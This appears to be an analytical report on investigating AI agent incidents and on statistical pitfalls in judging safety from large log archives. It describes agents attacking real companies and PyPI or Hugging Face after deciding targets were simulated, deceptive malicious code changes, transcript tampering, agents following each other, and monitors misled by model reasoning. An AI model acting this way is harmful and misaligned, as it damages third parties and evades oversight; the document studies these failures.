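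Leading questions are less informative, because a model that agrees with most accusations would confess whether or not it was biased. Researchers told the internal research model from another of the incidents that it had explained away evidence that its situation was real, and asked whether that was biased. It conceded at least part of the point every time, while Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript around 23% of the time. To tell whether these admissions reflect actual bias, the researchers would need to make the same accusation about a transcript with fair reasoning and see how often the model still agreed.

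Anthropic's offline AI monitor made much the same mistake with Mythos 5 as Anthropic had made in July. Given the full transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning to judge whether they were permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Human investigators could take the same precaution by having one person judge what an agent did before reading its stated reasons.

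### Why the other two models attacked

The July explanation for the three models' attacks was that Claude mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. The experiments suggest that the models attacked for different reasons.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It had identified the company as real. Its answers to follow-up questions described the company as real 89% of the time, but also claimed authorisation 75% of the time. Adding a domain record that showed the business was years old barely changed the model's behaviour. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. In this case, the record gave the model no new information, so the small difference isn't a sign that it ignored the evidence.

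A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything. A firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.7 acted on a belief that it had permission. That is plausible, but a model that gives no thought to permission and stops when told not to proceed would produce the same results. If the model did believe it had permission, it had hardly examined that belief. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, and when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had.

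The internal research model lost access to its assigned target when that machine shut down after 24 hours. It then tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Later it recognised the company as real and stopped. In July Anthropic found this encouraging and wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

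The warning was justified. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). If the decisions are closely related, most reruns might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

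The rate at which the model stopped fell from 5.5% to zero when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other details look fake, so the evidence of a real company did matter. When they began the model's reasoning for it with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%. Researchers needed this neutral version to tell how much of the effect came from merely interfering with the model's reasoning.

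When its instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, the model also gave up its task in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target. Part of the cause was therefore that it could neither solve the exercise nor leave it. Similarly, in the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a faulty setup prevented it.

### The same model in a British test

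The UK AISI incident is a useful comparison because internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, and the prompt did not deny it. Mythos 5 still called the software project's maintainer a "persona". The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's exercises may have contributed to the model's behaviour in those exercises, but the model could behave in much the same way without it.

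Järviniemi and colleagues tested this behaviour through *compaction*, in which a model that is running out of context writes a summary of its work and continues from it. In the original summary, the model called people personas, so a guess made early in the run later looked like an established fact. The researchers replaced such wording and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people.

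With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns. In Anthropic's experiment, one plain line had been enough to close off the original route. The difference may be due to momentum, because the model in the British transcript had already created an account and posted a malicious message. It may instead be due to where the researchers put the information.

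The researchers also examined the arguments that Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid, and several of these are simple errors about likelihood. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, as a sign of a staged target, but plenty of human programmers have such a file. In 21%, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise. But it had found the project by searching for that theme, so a match was practically guaranteed whether the maintainer was real or not.

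All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid, whatever the motive. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did in the same situation, which is stronger evidence because it makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation.

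They also considered whether new evidence might have justified Mythos 5's growing confidence that the maintainer was simulated. They gave another model, Opus 5, the tool calls and results from 25 continued attacks, without the attacker's reasoning, and asked for the overall likelihood ratio. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six, and favoured a link in one. So Mythos 5 usually grew more confident even though the evidence, as Opus 5 read it, counted against such a link.

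Newer models did better in a larger test of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at recognising an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

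To find out how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers would have to raise or lower that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. Counting how often models mention a test is not enough, because a model may notice a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

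### Misconfiguration or disposition

Anthropic's July account placed most of the blame on the misconfigured exercise, and its September account placed much more on the models. Blame can't be divided numerically between two causes when both are necessary. If the exercises had had no route to the internet, no model could have attacked PyPI from them. With that route open, the choice of model mattered a great deal. When Anthropic reran the exercise from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns.

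Those figures are not a general ranking of the models. At the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined in about 38% of reruns. Each model also ran for only one turn, continuing work that another model had started.

It is harder to say what in its training made Mythos 5 behave this way. Anthropic searched several models' training logs for mild forms of biased reasoning and found them in about 2% to 4% of episodes. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding biased reasoning. But the logged rates were a poor predictor of the models' later behaviour. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had similar rates late in training, yet Opus 4.6 did far worse in a separate test of biased reasoning.

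Anthropic therefore trained a second version of Mythos 5, starting from a copy saved partway through training and adding more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The saved copy had averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. The second version averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training.

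This comparison is better evidence of a cause than any trend in the training logs, but it covers only two branches of one training process. The released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other version was trained without that penalty, the penalty could explain some of the difference, since a model that has learned not to ask questions may also be less likely to ask whether it has permission.

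## How large volumes of logs allow selective argument

Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 dealt with a few transcripts that everyone agreed were important. In most arguments about safety, someone first has to choose which transcripts to show, and a large archive gives that person many more to choose from.

Anthropic's wide search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, none of them a threat against a user. At a hypothetical rate of one threat per million transcripts, an archive of that size would contain about 481 threats. A critic could then truthfully write that the model had threatened users in hundreds of cases, while the developer could truthfully reply that 99.9999% of the transcripts contained no threat.

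Neither statement is enough to judge the model. The critic leaves out the denominator, and the developer leaves out the number of people threatened. The type of behaviour also matters, because a rate of one in a million would be excellent for rude remarks but terrible for attacks on hospitals.

The same archive would contain about 481 examples of every other one-in-a-million behaviour, including admirable ones. Someone could therefore use true stories to portray the model as either cruel or kind. In the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, while about 700 agents took part. An article that quoted only the agent that stayed out could mislead readers even if every sentence were accurate.

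Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to draw conclusions from figures for all the transcripts and to use examples only to communicate them. Examples are more informative if the analyst picks them at random from all the confirmed cases. Ten random threats give some idea of a typical threat, but ten hand-picked ones may be the worst the analyst could find.

### Denominators, periods and thresholds

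Rates are only slightly harder to cherry-pick than anecdotes. Suppose the web shop is checking whether a new version of its coding agent is safer than the old one. The old version ran 100,000 sessions, had permission to delete data in 10,000 of them, and deleted live data in 50, including ten whole databases. The new version also ran 100,000 sessions, over four weeks. It had permission in only 2,500 and deleted live data in 25, including six whole databases. The first week accounted for a quarter of all its sessions and a quarter of those with permission, but for 16 of the 25 deletions and four of the six lost databases.

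The table gives the change in the deletion rate from the old version to the new one:

| What counts as a deletion | Per session, all four weeks | Per session, without the first week | Per session with permission, all four weeks | Per session with permission, without the first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any live data | down 50% | down 76% | up 100% | down 4% |
| A whole live database | down 40% | down 73% | up 140% | up 7% |

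All eight figures are correct. The shop's managers could report that deletions had fallen by 76%, and a critic that losses of whole databases had more than doubled.

The rate per session measures how often the shop loses data, and it fell because the shop gave the new version permission far less often. The rate per session with permission measures how the agent behaves when it is able to do harm, and that rate got worse over the four weeks. Leaving out the first week is reasonable if the shop found and fixed a fault that week, but not if the week merely looked bad. The rates for whole databases are also based on very few cases, and the "up 7%" depends on two lost databases.

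The participation rate in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents that used the message board took part. METR also reports that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. At most about 3.5% of all the agents that OpenAI had launched took part. The 90% figure is the best guide to what an agent does once it is among others planning an attack, while the 3.5% figure is more informative about how many agents ended up in that position.

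In the same investigation, METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50% used looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the grader. METR published both figures and explained the difference, but someone quoting the report could choose either.

The choice of period also affected the findings. METR saw no sign that agents had altered earlier parts of their transcripts by 13 July, the last day of the period OpenAI set for the investigation. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after that date, and METR cannot rule out that they altered their transcripts then.

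A dispute over Autosteer, a Tesla driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in its lane, shows how a bad denominator can make a crash rate misleading. In January 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla cited the figure in its defence after a fatal crash in 2018.

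Quality Control Systems, a statistical consulting firm, sued to get the data and published its own analysis in 2019. Many of the 43,781 cars had no mileage records for part of the time before the installation. Dividing crashes by too few miles overstates the earlier crash rate, which can make the later rate look like an improvement. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage records, the crash rate rose 59% after the installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

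That rise doesn't prove that Autosteer causes crashes. The 5,714 cars were only 13% of the total and may have differed from the rest, and the comparison includes miles driven with Autosteer off. But the 40% fall should never have been used as evidence that Autosteer prevents them. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness.

### Twenty tests, or four hundred

A wide choice of rates becomes more dangerous when some of the differences between them are due to chance. Analysts commonly call a difference between two models *statistically significant* at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*. An analyst who runs one such test on two identical models has a 5% chance of a false finding. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

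1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Twenty tests are not many for an archive of logs. An analyst who looks at 20 behaviours, with five thresholds for each, in four different periods, has

20 × 5 × 4 = 400

analyses to choose from. If the two models are identical, about 20 of these will be significant by chance. The 400 are not independent, since a threat that passes a strict threshold also passes a loose one, so the false findings will tend to come in clusters. The average is still 20. About ten will make the first model look safer and about ten the second, so supporters of either model will probably find something to publish.

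Even when some of the differences are real, more than half of the significant results can be false. If 20 of the 400 comparisons reflect a real difference and the tests detect 80% of those, the analyst gets 16 true findings. At a 5% significance threshold, the other 380 comparisons produce 19 false ones.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 400 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0125%. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, an analyst needs about 2.8 times as many transcripts, which a developer with millions of them can supply. However, only someone who knows that 400 tests were run can apply the correction,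 and a published report may mention just one.

Very large archives also make trivial differences statistically significant. With ten million transcripts from each model, a refusal rate of 1.01% differs significantly from a rate of 1.00% (the p-value is about 0.025), but the difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other. A scanner that is slightly less accurate on one model's transcripts could also produce the whole difference, and a larger archive would not correct that error.

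### Forking paths

Analysts can have the same problem without running more than one test or meaning to mislead anyone. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how. Write y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which cases to leave out and which groups to compare. An analyst who makes these choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). An analyst who makes them after seeing the data computes

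T(y; φ(y))

which is also a single test, but different data would have led to a different one. The usual p-value is correct only for the test chosen beforehand.

For example, an analyst expects the shop's agent to be more careless when users say a job is urgent. Overall, urgent and ordinary sessions are alike. In long sessions, though, the agent is more careless with urgent jobs, which makes sense because pressure builds over time. The analyst tests only the long sessions and gets a significant result. But a difference in short sessions would also have made sense, because the agent has less time to notice its mistakes. So would a difference among new customers or in sessions with several databases. If the analyst would have noticed and believed a difference in any of four separate groups, the chance of a false finding is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%.

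Gelman and Loken discuss a study of whether men's upper-body strength is related to their views on redistributing wealth. The study's main result was not significant for the American participants when the researchers used the same questions as in Denmark. They removed two questions that seemed unreliable in the United States, and the result became significant. The researchers may have had good reasons to remove the questions, but their decision depended on the data.

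Gelman and Loken regret that terms such as "fishing" and "p-hacking" have become popular, because they suggest deliberate cheating. Researchers who know they ran only one analysis then assume the criticism can't apply to them. The American Statistical Association has stated that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) replies that one also has to know which analyses they would have run on different data.

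Forking paths matter less when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are accurate. Logs usually provide big samples. But the measurements can be inaccurate, because whether an agent was "reckless" or "deceptive" is often a matter of judgement. The rates people most want to compare are also often tiny.

### Many analysts, one data set

An experiment with football data shows how far honest analysts can disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team used the same data, which covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees.

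The teams reported their answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work each explained little of the variation.

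The teams disagreed partly because the question was ambiguous. Some measured the unadjusted difference between players, while others tried to isolate bias by adjusting for innocent explanations, such as defenders committing more fouls. When the question is specifically about bias, 486 reasonable ways of analysing the data all give an odds ratio above 1, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. The answer could still be wrong, because the data did not include exactly how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, and a missing factor like that could account for the whole effect.

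The question "Does the agent behave recklessly?" is at least as ambiguous as the question about referees. Two teams with the same transcripts could reach opposite conclusions because one counts attempts and the other counts damage. They would disagree much less if they first agreed on what to measure.

AI models have made this kind of experiment easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses of three data sets, including the football data. Each agent received a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate. The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraging others to hunt for an analysis that supported it.

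The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most encouraging instructions. Telling agents to look for support made a much larger difference than telling them only that the hypothesis was plausible. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses, including 57% of those with the most encouraging instructions, but the instructions still shifted the results among the analyses it approved. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may be better at either resisting or following such instructions.

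This also makes selective argument easy. If one in ten sound analyses favours a developer, a developer that orders 22 has about a 90% chance of getting at least one favourable analysis. It could publish only that analysis, with its data and code, and a reviewer would find no error. Bertran and colleagues therefore want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to disclose the prompts and report the results of other defensible analyses.

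### When the job is to show that a system is safe

Some documents are written to argue for one conclusion. A *safety case*, for example, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Standards for railways and cars require safety cases, and AI developers' risk reports serve a similar purpose.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identified. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Leveson would rather have safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Large archives of logs make the bias worse, because nearly every transcript in them shows nothing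 going wrong and a team can always add more.

The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, he said that work on the safety case had produced a large amount of paper to support the claim that the aircraft was safe, but had missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

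Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they think some other objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

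The most developed reply is *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which would make the search for objections part of the safety case. The team has to search systematically for *defeaters*, specific doubts that could undermine the argument, and record each one with its answer. It can also write a *countercase*, a complete argument that the system is not safe. Outside reviewers are a good defence against bias too, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly late.

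If the shop argued that its agent handles live data safely because 100,000 sessions had passed without a loss, a team writing a countercase would search the same logs for near misses. They might find 37 sessions in which the agent tried to delete a live database and the permission system stopped it. The shop's original team could easily have overlooked these sessions because no data was lost.

Looking for defeaters, or objections to a safety argument, only helps if the objections are serious. A team that chooses its own defeaters can choose easy ones. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias when there is no systematic process. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) says that defeaters are still ad hoc and hard to review, and proposes a standard form for documenting them.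 It would be better to have different people, with the same access to the logs, argue the case against safety, and to judge them by the problems they find.

The criticism may also be unfair in singling out safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. The question became less persuasive after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators criticised the arrangement that let Boeing employees do some of the regulator's work. Confirmation bias is probably a danger wherever the people who assess a system want it to pass, whatever kind of document they write.

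### Summaries written by AI

Nobody can read a very large archive in full, so AI models increasingly select which parts people see. METR's transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, for example, numbered about 1,300, and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, one person reading full-time at 250 words per minute would need almost 100 years to read them all.

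METR had six days and relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed many sub-agents of their own. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free of charge. That is roughly $300 worth per transcript, though some of it was used for other analyses. UK AISI's check of shorter transcripts had cost about 33 pence each, partly because a narrow question is much cheaper to answer than "what happened here?"

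The analysis agents wrote well over 1,000 pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The summaries also tended to be biased in favor of the agents they described. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocuous description. The analysis agent did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and that agent replied that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the project's owner might have approved it too.

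METR has no specific evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose. But it can't rule out deliberate deception elsewhere in the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself took part in the attack. METR also suspects that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the errors did not all favour the same conclusion.

A small slant can grow when models summarise other models' summaries. Suppose each round of summarising drops 30% of the incriminating details and 10% of the excusing ones. After three rounds, 34% of the incriminating details (0.7³) and 73% of the excusing ones (0.9³) remain. If the original transcript had equal numbers of each, the final summary would have more than twice as many excusing details as incriminating ones.

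METR says that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which is clearly true. Giving the agents better instructions improved the results somewhat. Investigators could also give the same transcripts to a model from a different developer, or have one agent argue that the behaviour was deceptive and another that it was innocent. Either way, somebody should check a random sample of the summaries against the transcripts, because people who check only the anecdotes that the agents selected may catch false statements but won't learn what the agents left out.

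### Deciding before looking

The most direct protection against selective analysis is to fix the question before anyone sees the answer. Before opening October's logs, the shop could write:

We will compare the two versions of the agent in October sessions where it had permission to delete data. We will count any deletion of live data, meaning any table or database with an entry less than seven days old. Two people who do not know which version they are reading will label every flagged session. We will call the new version safer only if its deletion rate is lower and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

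This plan fixes the denominator, period, category and threshold before the shop sees the data. The shop should give a copy to somebody outside the company, since otherwise nobody else can tell whether it wrote the plan before or after looking. The order is hard to prove with logs because the developer usually has them already, so a plan is much more convincing if it covers sessions that have not happened yet.

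Analysts rarely know enough at the start to write a good plan, so they need to explore one half of the logs and test what they find on the other. They can run all 400 analyses on the first half. If no real differences exist, they will get about 20 false findings. When they repeat those 20 tests on the second half, only about one will be significant again, and it has an even chance of pointing the opposite way. They can also apply the Bonferroni correction to the 20 repeated tests, which lowers the chance of any false confirmation to 5%.

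The split has to keep related sessions together. If a customer with an odd database has sessions in both halves, the same oddity can produce the same false finding twice, so whole customers or whole types of task should go in one half. Splitting doesn't help much with very rare events. Anthropic's four incidents would leave two in each half, too few to confirm any pattern. In such cases, only later logs or reruns could realistically confirm one.

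Blind labelling is as important here as in checking a scanner. In the football study, two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs without knowing the research question, and their ratings agreed closely. The analyst can remove the model's name from transcripts and mix those from old and new versions in random order, though an experienced reader may still recognise a model by its style. AI judges need similar care because they sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, as Dubois and colleagues note.

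Even a good plan contains choices that another careful analyst would have made differently. In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* notes that Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this for researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams. The shop's table of eight results is a small multiverse. It shows that the choice of denominator matters most, because every rate per session fell while three of the four rates per session with permission rose.

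The analyst has to argue for the calculation that fits the claim, rather than count how many calculations support it. The shop could add 20 more ways of calculating the rate per session and announce that most analyses found an improvement, but these would all use the same denominator and provide no new information about how the agent behaves when it has permission.

Somebody also has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Critics have warned that a multiverse with no such limits becomes a "black hole", where good analyses are lost among arbitrary ones. But a fixed list of choices can miss some that analysts make. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 analytical decisions from their agents' work, and about a third did not fit the list Bertran's team had prepared. Balaji and colleagues propose having AI models extract the choices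 from the code of many completed analyses, with people checking the result against that code. An analyst could then see where others had chosen differently, but this method again relies on AI summaries.

### Harms nobody foresaw

An obvious objection to specifying behaviours in advance is that nobody would have thought to specify the worst ones. Before July 2026, few evaluators would have planned to count agents that set up a message board or falsified their own tool calls. An investigator who looked only for behaviours on a list would have missed both.

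An analysis plan limits what an analyst may conclude, but the analyst can still look beyond it. Gelman and Loken themselves call it completely reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses in light of the data. A well-documented break-in is still real even if the investigator found it by accident, and no one should wait for a confirmatory study before shutting down an agent that is attacking someone.

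An investigator who finds a behaviour in the logs needs a new plan before saying how common it is or which model is worse. Suppose an investigator reading October's transcripts notices an agent hiding a failed test from a user, writes a definition based on that case, and finds 30 more in the same month. The 31 cases are real, but the definition may fit October's examples unusually well, and the investigator might never have counted this behaviour in a month without a striking example. The investigator can publish the cases at once, labelled as exploratory, and then settle the definition before counting cases in November's transcripts.

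Analysts can also prepare for behavior they haven't predicted. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving AI scanners an "other" category for cases that fit none of the listed ones. A plan can also specify effects instead of methods, such as any contact with a system outside the test. UK AISI's alert about data leaving through Tor worked this way, so it could catch an agent's attack on a software project on GitHub without anyone having to predict the attack.

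More worryingly, a developer could use an advance plan to avoid reporting bad news. It could register a narrow question and an easy threshold, then truthfully report that its model had passed, even though its staff had seen something much worse in the same logs. The plan should therefore also commit the developer to reporting any serious harm that anyone finds while carrying it out, whether or not the plan mentions that harm.

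## Who may inspect the logs and what is published

The developer that writes an analysis plan usually also owns the logs, and nobody outside the company can read them without its permission. It can also select the evidence by setting the terms of access. Suppose the web shop invites an outside investigator to look into the loss of `orders`. The shop can hand over the logs from that afternoon and withhold those from the previous month, when the agent may have deleted smaller tables. It can ask the investigator to find out what the agent did, but not which manager gave the agent permission to delete databases. It can remove passages from the report and choose when to publish it. Customers could then get the wrong idea of how the shop runs its agents, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

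Control over publication also affects what customers should conclude if no report appears. Say the investigator reports a serious fault 80% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't, and the shop blocks half of the reports that contain one. The probability that nothing appears is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if there is a serious fault

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if there isn't

If an owner doesn't publish the results of a review, customers who know about the review should treat the silence as a bad sign, with a likelihood ratio of 8. Customers who never heard of the review can't make this inference, so the owner benefits from keeping it quiet. An owner who announces the review and its publication date in advance gives up most of this advantage.

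### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI at first planned to give the investigators of the Hugging Face attack two days on its premises at the end of July, but it invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The extra visits mattered a great deal because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had been far from complete.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but they exclude the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

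The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

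The choice of questions affects where the blame seems to lie. METR could report the benchmark developers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which drives agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher also mentioned that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR could not investigate this because it was out of scope.

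About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun it from an edited transcript the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5. METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face depends mostly on what the agents wrote at the time, the sort of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

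OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report mentions a redaction. The terms were better than in June, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

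### METR at Anthropic

The agreement that Anthropic announced in September for its own four incidents is broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

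The eight weeks, counted from the announcement on 9 September, ended on 4 November. METR published two reports about Anthropic the next day. Both concern the use of AI to speed up AI research at the company, and neither is the incident investigation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can work in practice. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

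One of those conclusions went against the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. The right to redact evidence did not stop METR from publishing this opinion, but it did keep readers from judging the opinion for themselves. This is a particular problem because METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

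An earlier exercise needed less trust of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the full chain of thought. METR could state that, apart from removals noted in the report, none of the four had taken out anything important to its conclusions. Readers would miss this difference if they knew only that both reports were "independent".

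### Embedded evaluators

Both companies have since moved towards *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so it would not have had a pre-release test.

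On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like" access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

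OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to "scoped rules of access".

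| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto a report. It can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
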